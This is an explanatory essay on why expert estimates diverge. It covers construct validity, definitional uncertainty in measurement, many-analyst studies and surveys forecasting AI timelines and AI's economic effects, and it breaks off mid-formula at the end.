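# What Wide Disagreement Among Experts Says About the Thing Being Estimated

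## What a spread of expert estimates is made of

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers to answer one of two similar questions. One group estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other estimated the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, about 70 years later.

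Governments, companies and researchers ask experts to estimate quantities that lie in the future or that nobody can measure directly. Their answers to what looks like the same question sometimes differ by decades, or by factors of a thousand. The spread is the observed range of these answers, whatever its cause. A wide spread may mean that the experts disagree about the facts, in which case more evidence should help. It may also mean that the question had no definite answer, in which case more evidence will do little until someone rewrites the question. Most of the useful vocabulary for this problem comes from psychological testing and metrology, the science of measurement, which both faced it long before anyone surveyed AI researchers.

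### The quantity behind the number

A target quantity is the thing someone sets out to estimate. GDP growth in 2030 is a fairly simple example, because statistical offices will eventually publish a figure that forecasters can compare with their estimates. Some target quantities are constructs, which nobody can observe directly and whose value depends on a theory or a definition. Examples include intelligence and potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation.

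Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what it takes to show that a test measures a construct such as proneness to anxiety. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. But a psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The psychologist could check whether high scorers strike their friends as tense, whether scores track an existing anxiety scale, and whether scores are unrelated to career aims, as they should be if ambition is not the explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which all this evidence together supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

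Validity is the degree to which a measure or question captures the quantity it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or closely similar measurements give similar results. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but inaccurate. The gap between the tasks and occupations questions is reliable in this sense, since it exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, but its persistence does not establish what either question measured. Consistency can even be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among primary school children would be a suspect measure of intelligence, because it would measure little besides age.

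Their account also explains why a mismatch between two measures is hard to diagnose. If two tests are supposed to measure the same construct and their scores don't agree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct itself, and the correlation alone cannot show which. Likewise, a 70-year gap between the answers to two survey questions may come from a fault in the tasks question, in the occupations question, or in the assumption that both concern a single event.

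A construct can be vague even when researchers have defined it carefully. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, so a field that knows few of those laws will have loose constructs. Psychologists will know precisely what anxiety is, they say, only when they know all the laws that involve it. They offer temperature as an encouraging example. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others, then found that a column of mercury gave more regular results than touch, and later explained both by the motion of particles. By then, nobody treated touch as the standard. An early dispute about temperature would therefore have been partly about words and partly about physics, and careful definitions could not have completely separated the two. Some constructs that experts now estimate may be in the same position.

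### How much the definition leaves out

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that arises because any definition of a measurand, the quantity that someone intends to measure, includes only so much detail. The JCGM adds in a note that this is the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of that quantity, so getting below it requires a more detailed definition rather than better instruments.

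JCGM's *2.3 measurand* gives the example of a steel rod whose length is wanted at 20 °C but measured at 23 °C, so the measurement has to be corrected. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, according to Doiron (2007) in *20 °C*, a history of the standard temperature for industrial measurement. A one-metre rod therefore grows by about 0.036 millimetres over those three degrees. If someone asks for the rod's length without naming a temperature, and the temperature could reasonably be anything from 15 °C to 25 °C, correct answers can differ by up to 0.12 millimetres.

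This was a real problem for industry. In 1915 an international conference declared that industrial length standards should have their stated size at 0 °C, the temperature of melting ice. American gauge makers adopted 20 °C during the First World War, while British practice favoured 62 °F, or 16.67 °C. Even if both makers had measured correctly, a metre-long steel gauge made to the 1915 rule and another made to the American one would differ by 0.24 millimetres when laid side by side. Brass gauges would differ by 0.48 millimetres, because brass expands about twice as much. Even within the US Bureau of Standards, Doiron reports, most chemists wanted 20 °C and most electrical specialists 25 °C, and the staff member who reviewed the matter in 1918 doubted that one temperature could suit everyone. The International Committee for Weights and Measures ended the dispute on 15 April 1931 by adopting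 20 °C. The choice had to be negotiated because no measurement of a rod could have shown which temperature was right.

Whether definitional uncertainty matters depends on how much precision the user needs. The difference between the British and American temperatures changed the length of steel by about 0.04 millimetres per metre, which Doiron says caused no serious trouble given the manufacturing tolerances of the time. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses a similar case, the diameter of a drilled hole. "The diameter" is a good enough definition for rough work but may not be for precise work, because no real hole is a perfect circle and its width depends on where one measures.

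Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) say in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that most quantities people measure in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. They therefore object to a proposal to define measurement uncertainty as doubt about "the true value" of a quantity, because they think that wording fits only quantities with a single true value. The same objection applies to expert estimates. If the question leaves a range of values equally legitimate, two experts can give different numbers and both be right, and a spread no wider than that range needs no further explanation.

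The comparison with the rod is limited because engineers know how much steel expands with heat, so they can calculate the effect of an unstated temperature and correct for it. Nobody has a comparable coefficient for how many years an estimate shifts when "task" is replaced by "occupation" in the question.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Here, disagreement means the difference between experts' best estimates, and uncertainty means the range of values that one expert considers possible. Two experts can disagree widely even though each is quite certain, or give the same best estimate even though both are very uncertain.

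Published summaries often don't separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey to show the two separately, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. In his version, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. That 55-year gap represents uncertainty. For 2048 alone, a quarter of the experts gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. This looks like disagreement, though some of it may come from pooling answers to differently worded questions. Earlier charts of the survey instead drew a narrow band around the average forecast. That band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, and it shrinks as more people respond. Grace and colleagues warn that the band was narrower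 in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and that the predictions had not converged.

Where each expert supplies a full probability distribution, a standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the total exactly. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Imagine picking one expert at random and then drawing a value X from that expert's distribution. Then

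Var(X) = E[Var(X | expert)] + Var(E[X | expert])

The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures uncertainty. The second term is the variance of their means, which measures disagreement.

Two equally weighted experts might give distributions with means of 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average within-expert variance is then 1. The mean of the two means is 4, and each expert's mean is 2 away from it, so the between-expert variance is 2² = 4. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and disagreement makes up 80% of it. If both experts were much less sure, with standard deviations of 4, the within-expert variance would be 16 and the total 20. Disagreement would then make up only 20% of the total, even though the experts' means would be just as far apart.

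The method needs answers without enormous outliers, which surveys about the distant future do not always provide. Adamczewski's tables include respondents' estimates of how many years must pass before the tasks milestone becomes 90% likely. The median is 50 years, but the mean is about 457,000 because a few respondents entered gigantic numbers. A variance computed from such data would almost entirely reflect those few answers, which is a good reason to report percentiles, as Adamczewski does.

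### Why the means differ

The split into 1 and 4 would be the same whatever the reason the two experts differ. Suppose they are economists forecasting next year's economic growth in per cent. One may expect a weak year and the other a boom. Or both may expect real growth of 2% and inflation of 4%, but one of them took the question to be about nominal growth, which includes inflation and so comes to roughly 6%. In that case they agree about both growth and inflation, but the formula still attributes 80% of the variance to disagreement.

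Confusion about the definition can also add to the within-expert variance. An economist who notices that the question is ambiguous may widen her own distribution to cover both readings, and her doubt about what the question means then counts as uncertainty about the economy. Or the confusion may not show up in either term. If one economist had expected real growth of 4% and the other nominal growth of 4%, their means would have coincided, the between-expert variance would have been zero, and their disagreement about the economy would have gone unnoticed.

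So the cause has to come from somewhere other than the formula. There are five main candidates, and several can operate at once.

Experts may use different definitions. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on other people and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some respondents to the AI survey may have thought the occupations question required employers to actually adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

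Experts may rely on different evidence or different models. Grace and colleagues list forecasts of advanced AI derived from explicit models, with median dates that run from 2052 to later than 3000. A modeller who expects progress to follow computing power and one who expects it to depend on rare insights can share a definition of advanced AI and still give dates centuries apart. Differing definitions may also explain some of the spread in this list, because some of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence and others "transformative" AI, and a system could transform the economy without being general.

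Experts' values affect their estimates when the quantity being estimated involves a judgement of good and bad. The same survey asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" for humanity. Two people who foresee the same world, say one in which machines do all the work and governments pay everyone an income, might put it in different categories. Values can also shift a purely factual estimate, if an expert thinks false reassurance would do more harm than a false alarm and so gives a more alarming number.

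Some experts would have given a different number if the question had been worded slightly differently. A change in answers caused by a change of wording that should make no difference is called a framing effect. Adamczewski concedes that where framing effects are large, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

Selection determines which experts' estimates enter the data, whereas the other causes make the experts themselves differ. About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. In a methods *FAQ* (2025) from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, Katja Grace reports that women took part at about 66% of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the base rate and expected human-level AI sooner. She considers the likely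 distortion small, partly because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers in question. A panel chosen by invitation, or made up of people who already study the question, could be skewed much further, and its spread could as easily be too narrow as too wide.

Three views of wide spreads emphasize different causes. The first is that experts who give very different numbers are mostly answering different questions, so a sharper definition would bring many of their estimates closer together. The second is that they understand the question the same way but hold different beliefs about the world, which only evidence can reconcile. The third is that many experts have no settled number in mind before someone asks, and the wording of the question largely produces the number they give.

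## The view that experts who disagree widely are answering different questions

Competent people who study the same evidence should arrive at similar numbers, so if their numbers are far apart, they were most likely estimating different things. This argument depends on ruling out differences in ability and evidence. Nobody can do that in an ordinary expert survey, because every expert brings different reading, models and experience.

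Many-analyst studies are a better test of this view. The organizers give many teams the same data and the same written question, and each team analyses the data in its own way and reports an estimate. Differences in evidence or wording therefore cannot explain why the estimates differ. The remaining possible explanations are how each team understood the question, which methods it chose and whether it made mistakes. An estimand is the precisely stated quantity that a statistical analysis is meant to estimate, and on this view the main cause is usually that the teams derived different estimands from the same question.

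### Twenty-nine teams and one question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off the field, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 146,028 player-referee pairs, made up of 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people had rated the skin tone of the players whose photographs were available.

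The results were odds ratios comparing the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin with the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players received red cards in 0.40% of their games, the rate for the darkest-skinned players would be about 0.36% under the lowest estimate, 0.52% under the median and 1.2% under the highest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences. This supports the argument by elimination because it makes incompetence a less likely cause.

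The full range makes the disagreement look greater than it was. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise (the confidence interval for 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and both teams had originally reported their results in other units. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* lists this as a general problem, because a summary of many teams' results assumes a common scale and some analyses do not naturally produce a number on it.

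### Four readings of the red-card question

There is no reason to expect different research questions to have the same answer, as Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* They cite a 2021 reanalysis of the red-card data by the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the task.

Some teams took the question literally and compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players received red cards, without adjusting for anything else about the players. Most took it to be about racial bias, meaning whether referees treat two players differently when only their skin tone differs. Other teams tried to predict red cards as accurately as possible and then checked whether skin tone was a useful predictor. Still others were exploring, and used unusual methods to add something new to the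 crowd's results.

The literal question and the question about bias can have different correct answers. For example, referees might ignore skin tone completely, while defenders receive red cards in 0.6% of games and forwards in 0.3%. If two-thirds of dark-skinned players are defenders but only one-third of light-skinned players are, dark-skinned players will receive red cards in 0.5% of games and light-skinned players in 0.4%. One team could then correctly report that dark-skinned players get 25% more red cards per game, and another that referees show no bias. More data would make both teams more certain without bringing their answers closer together.

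Predicting red cards requires yet another analysis, and including the number of goals each player has scored may improve the predictions. But a player who gets a red card must leave the game and miss the next one, which gives him less time to score. Adjusting for goals would therefore distort an estimate of referees' bias. Six of the 29 teams included goals.

Silberzahn and colleagues left their question open to more than one interpretation. They motivated it by describing how prejudice could lead a referee to see an ambiguous foul as severe, but they also wrote that the data offered no opportunity to identify causal relations.

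Most teams had reported a method and a result without stating what they wanted to estimate, so Auspurg and Brüderl decided against sorting them by their reading of the question to see how much of the spread lay between the groups. Instead they chose racial bias as the estimand and worked out how much the answer could vary among researchers who all had that aim. They listed the variables that such a researcher could reasonably adjust for, and left out goals. Age, height and weight could each be absent, linear or curved. A player's position could be absent or come in a short or a long list of categories. A model could include the player's club, his country or neither, and could also include the share of games he had won. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models. Auspurg and Brüderl ran all of them, a procedure known as multiverse analysis.

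The models' median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. But the standard deviation across the models was 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 teams, and every model's ratio was above 1.

This comparison overstates the narrowing. The two extreme teams account for much of the 0.45, and the standard deviation of the other 27 estimates is about 0.18. As Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge, a multiverse analysis also leaves out the mistakes human teams make in coding and data preparation. A fairer comparison uses the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had tried to estimate racial bias. Those teams made all their own choices, and their estimates had a median of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a little over half the figure for the 27. Even that difference may not come entirely from the shared estimand, since a team that makes its question clear may also be more careful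 in other ways.

The gap between the literal question and the question about bias also probably didn't matter much in these data. The simplest of the 486 models adjusted only for the number of games, so their results in effect answered the literal question, and those results fell in the same narrow range as the rest. Most of the narrowing must have had other causes, such as leaving goals out of the models and not using the more exotic methods. It is debatable whether a team that deliberately picks an exotic method is answering a different question or answering the same one in an odd way.

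Agreement on an estimand also doesn't make the estimate right. For example, the red card data did not include how many minutes each player spent on the field. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an omitted variable with only small to modest links to skin tone and red cards could make the result statistically insignificant, and they think it fairly likely that the apparent bias would vanish with better data.

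### A more carefully worded question

Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, tried to give their analysts a clearer question. They asked 16 groups whether marital status influences the incidence of cardiovascular disease. They chose "influence" to indicate that they wanted a causal effect, and "incidence", which means new cases, to suggest following people over time. They also specified which diseases counted and asked for a comparison between people who had never married and married people living with their partner. All the groups used a long-running survey of older people in Europe and Israel.

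Ten groups followed people over time, and their estimates of the relative risk for people who had never married ran from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six relied wholly or partly on surveys taken at a single point in time, which show who has already had a heart attack or stroke. Their estimates ran from 0.72 to 1.02.

One team then varied a single choice at a time. With the same definitions, adjustments and type of regression, people who had never married had a 24% lower risk in data from a single point in time and a 10% higher risk when the team followed them over time. Other choices mattered much less. The 16 groups had adjusted for 14 different sets of variables, but when the team tried each set in the analysis over time, the relative risk ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16. When the team changed the definitions of disease and marital status, it ranged from 1.10 to 1.23.

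This is better evidence for the view than the red-card study. The result reversed direction when analysts counted existing cases instead of new ones, while choices that didn't change the target made little difference. It does not quite settle the matter, because counting existing cases might be a bad way of answering the intended question. Kowall and colleagues suggest that never-married men may be more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, so a count of survivors would miss them. Analysts who overlooked this would have had the right estimand but the wrong method. In a commentary, *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (2025), Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò note that the study never spells out exactly how the estimands differed. At least one group of analysts didn't think the question was about causes, despite the word "influence". Rohrer and colleagues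 think many expert analysts lack the skill to state an estimand precisely.

### What happened when organizers fixed the design

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation. They had 146 research teams estimate how eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the chance of working full-time. DACA is a US programme, begun in 2012, that gives work permits to some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

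In the first stage, the organizers specified the question, the source of the data and the years to use, and let the teams choose everything else. In the second, they also required teams to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who were too old but otherwise eligible, and see how full-time work changed in each group after the programme began. In the third, the organizers kept this design and supplied data they had already cleaned. They measured the spread of the teams' answers by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers.

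| Stage | What the organizers fixed | Interquartile range of estimates | Interquartile range of sample sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Question and data source | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| 2 | Also the research design | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | About 0 |

So the spread of estimates became slightly wider after the research design was fixed, even though the teams' sample sizes became much more alike. The figures for the estimates give more weight to the more precise ones, but the unweighted ranges follow the same pattern, at 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7 points.

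Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute the wider spread in the second stage largely to teams that did not fully follow the prescribed design. The organizers read the teams' code and found that only a minority had applied the definition of the eligible group exactly. Some departures were small, such as including people who had arrived at 16 when the rule said before 16. A few teams departed further by including non-veterans where the rule called for veterans, probably because they had misread a code in the data. Teams that matched the definition exactly tended to report larger effects, similar to those most teams found in the third stage, while the other teams' estimates stayed closer to the first-stage results. The second-stage estimates therefore formed two clusters.

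If that explanation is right, the result damages the view less than it first appears to, because many of the teams were still studying different groups of people. It also means that giving experts a definition is not enough to make them use it. The improvement in the third stage came when the organizers applied the definition themselves, which removed data preparation mistakes as well as any remaining differences of interpretation.

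The three stages are not a clean test, though. None of the changes in the variance of the estimates was statistically significant. In the third stage, when everyone used the same cleaned data, individual estimates still ranged from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65. The organizers had also accidentally left one eligibility rule out of the first-stage instructions, so the second stage changed more than the design. More importantly, the first-stage question was already much more precise than the one about red cards. It specified the population and the years, and defined full-time work as usually working at least 35 hours a week. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of prescribing a method than about the effect of replacing a vague question with a clear one.

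Breznau, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with this view. They gave 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' numerical results and conclusions varied widely. The organizers then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results unexplained. If different estimands had caused most of the spread, the coded decisions should have explained more of it. A defender of the view can reply that a list of decisions does not state what each team was trying to estimate, but that reply would be more convincing if the defender had such statements from the teams.

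### One hundred published claims

The studies so far each concern a single question, and their organizers may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a broader project that took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and had at least five people independently reanalyse the original data for each claim. The researchers counted a result as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. By that standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result, and 57% did with a tolerance of 0.20. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the reanalyses reaching the same conclusion as the original study, 24% finding no effect or proving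 inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

The project had already removed some of the ambiguity that this view emphasizes. The organizers dropped studies whose claims were too vague to connect with a single statistical result, and they gave the reanalysts the original articles. The 34% comes from a task in which the organizers also specified details, such as which data to use or which cases to exclude, when the original article contained several relevant analyses. The results still varied a great deal, which suggests that obvious vagueness is not the whole explanation.

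Many subtler ambiguities could have remained. The organizers deliberately chose claims in conceptual rather than statistical language, so each reanalyst still had to turn a verbal claim into an estimand. Aczel and colleagues consider ambiguous hypotheses a plausible source of the variation but say they could not test this in a controlled way. A controlled test would have required giving some reanalysts a precise estimand and others only the verbal claim.

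Two other patterns in the results have more than one possible explanation. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. This could be because an experiment settles in advance which groups to compare, but experiments also tend to involve fewer variables, which leaves analysts fewer choices of any kind. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects than the original studies, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, which would widen the gap even if everyone had the same estimand.

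### Does a clear estimand just remove legitimate choices?

Fixing an estimand rules out some analyses, and critics can object that this alone would make the results more alike, as any restriction might. If an organizer told every team to use the same regression with the same variables, their answers would probably converge, but that wouldn't show whether the teams had been answering different questions before. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman write that, in practice, researchers often disagree about which analyses are justified, so each may end up with a different multiverse, and the choice of estimand becomes one more decision that can affect the result.

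Part of the objection is easy to answer. If red cards reduce the number of goals, an analysis that adjusts for goals scored is not a legitimate way to estimate referees' bias, so a researcher interested in bias loses nothing by excluding it. There is also some evidence from analysts who chose their own methods. The ten red-card teams that were trying to estimate bias still got fairly similar estimates. In the study of marital status, the 14 sets of adjustments that the groups chose gave similar answers within a single design, so restricting the choice of adjustments would have made little difference there.

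But someone has to choose the estimand, and that choice can be as contentious as the original question. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give an example from research on technology and teenagers' well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a large set of analyses on three data sets and concluded that any association between well-being and the use of digital technology was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their decisions, ran their own set of analyses on the same data and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Both findings could be correct, because the first group had asked about digital technology and adolescents in general, and the second about social media and girls. With a sharper definition, readers would know which number answers which question, but researchers could still disagree about which question matters.

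### What should happen when the definition gets sharper

If experts give different numbers mainly because they have different quantities in mind, defining the quantity more precisely should reduce the spread. The size of the reduction should depend on how much the answers to the different questions differ. In the red-card data, choosing between the literal question and the question about bias would have made little difference, but in the study of marital status, the choice between existing and new cases changed the relative risk from 0.76 to 1.10.

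The prediction applies only if experts actually use the sharper definition. Given the experience of the 146 teams, an organizer who finds that experts still disagree as widely would have to check whether they used it before concluding that the definition was irrelevant. This is fairly easy to check when teams hand over their code and much harder when an expert only writes down a date or a probability.

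Forecasters also lack the common data set that the analysts had. A sharper definition should remove only the part of the spread in their forecasts that came from differing definitions, and the new wording may still be somewhat ambiguous. Macroeconomic estimates are a good place to test whether definitions explain the spread, because economists can often match the quantities closely. If experts who demonstrably use the same definition still give widely different numbers, they must differ about something else.

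## The view that experts share the question and disagree about the answer

Some quantities, such as GDP growth, leave little room for experts to interpret the question differently. If one economist expects US real GDP to grow by 2% a year until 2030 and another expects 4%, they can bet on it, and the loser can't claim to have meant something else. On this view, experts who disagree widely often have the same quantity in mind but different models of how the world works.

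A model in this sense can be informal. One economist may compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity, and expect a similar delay. Another may think AI will speed up scientific research so much that earlier technologies are a poor guide. They can agree about what GDP means and how electricity spread, and still disagree about AI, because no past economy had machines that did most of its research.

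The evidence that would settle their dispute may take years to arrive. A quicker test is to ask experts to assume one of the disputed facts is settled. If they disagreed mainly about that fact, their estimates should move much closer together. If the estimates stay far apart, they probably disagree about something else.

### Climate damage from a given amount of warming

For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts, including economists and natural scientists, how much global warming would reduce world output. He gave them all the same scenarios, such as a rise of 3 °C by 2090, so different expectations about temperature could not explain differences in their answers. Yet the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as the mainstream economists'.

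Different models of the world could easily produce such a gap. An economist might reason that weather has little effect on offices and factories and that farmers can change their crops. An ecologist might reason that the economy relies on irreplaceable ecosystems that could collapse.

But climate damage is harder to define than GDP growth. No statistical office publishes a figure for the output the world has lost to warming, and experts can disagree about whether the loss of a coral reef counts and how much money it is worth. Some of the gap may therefore have come from experts defining damage differently. A cleaner test would use a quantity that an official statistic defines.

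### Forecasts that assume the same AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran such a test between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the US public. Respondents received historical data and detailed rules for settling each question, and spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

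Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 economists and AI experts took part. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the survey's category of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the main results.

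The survey described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. Respondents were told that the scenarios described capabilities and that adoption could take longer.

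Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They also forecast growth and other economic measures, first all things considered and then assuming each scenario in turn. The economists' forecasts of average annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030 were as follows.

| Assumption | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (all things considered) | | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.0% |
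| Slow AI progress | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Moderate AI progress | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% |
| Rapid AI progress | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% |

If the economists had disagreed mainly because they expected AI to progress at different rates, their forecasts should have converged once they all assumed the same scenario. The forecasts moved only slightly closer together for slow and moderate progress, and they moved further apart for rapid progress. The middle half of the rapid-progress forecasts spanned 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 when the economists weren't given a scenario to assume.

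The economists' written explanations suggest why. Many pointed to the long delays before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy, chips and data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the organisations behind the survey, reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles. The economists disagree about how an economy responds to a new technology, even when they all assume the same technology.

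### Splitting the variance four ways

Karger and colleagues measured these disagreements by applying the law of total variance to scenarios as well as to experts. They had asked each economist for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, both for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress, and they fitted a normal distribution to each set of answers. From these distributions and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the implied mean and variance of growth if progress is not rapid, which combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

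The total variance then has four sources. Each economist is uncertain what growth will be in a given scenario and which scenario will come true, and economists disagree with each other about both. The table gives each source's share of the total variance for GDP growth and for labor force participation, which is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
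| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI and much less about how fast AI will progress. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario for AI progress is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. They found the same pattern for household income, unemployment and wealth inequality.

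Disagreement of either sort is much smaller than uncertainty, though. The standard deviation of all the growth forecasts together is 1.49 percentage points. Uncertainty within scenarios alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.33 points, while disagreement within scenarios alone would produce only 0.60. An economist who expects 2% growth and one who expects 3% will usually each consider the other's number quite possible.

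Labor force participation in 2050 is a better example of wide disagreement. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050, and its standard deviation roughly triples, from 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Among the AI experts, it accounts for 61.7% of the variance for 2050, more than their uncertainty does. One economist may expect displaced workers to find new kinds of jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation, while another expects many of them to stop looking. These views imply similar numbers for the first few years but very different ones after 25 years.

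However, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI in 2050, and the analysis would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. The 39.7% therefore partly measures disagreement about AI. The 2030 forecasts are better evidence on whether economists disagree about AI or about economics, because the scenarios describe AI in that year.

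### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham writes, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will improve, and less over AI's current economic impact, how quickly people will adopt it, or how easily its services can replace human ones.

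Two of the forecasts he lists illustrate the argument. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in their main scenario that machines will be able to do all tasks within 20 years, and get growth of about 18% a year. Acemoglu could accept that full automation would cause enormous growth and still expect very little from AI that affects 4.6% of tasks.

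*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats AI progress as an input in much the same way. Its model converts a path of AI capabilities into paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Two people who accept such a model can get different forecasts only by putting different assumptions into it.

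Cunningham's view and the survey result are both versions of the idea that experts share the question. They differ about which facts are in dispute, partly because they draw the line between AI and economics in different places. Cunningham counts adoption as an economic matter. But whether it pays to automate a task depends partly on the price of AI, and Karger and colleagues included low cost in their definition of capability. The 23% in Acemoglu's calculation could therefore count as a matter of either AI or economics.

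They are also explaining different spreads. Cunningham's spread comes from published models, and a model's output is not always its maker's best estimate. The 30-point figure comes from a model called GATE, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. The survey's spread comes from economists' own forecasts, half of which lie between 2% and 3%.

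The mathematics of the variance split also helps to reconcile the two findings. Disagreement about the scenario contributes

(difference in expected growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress)

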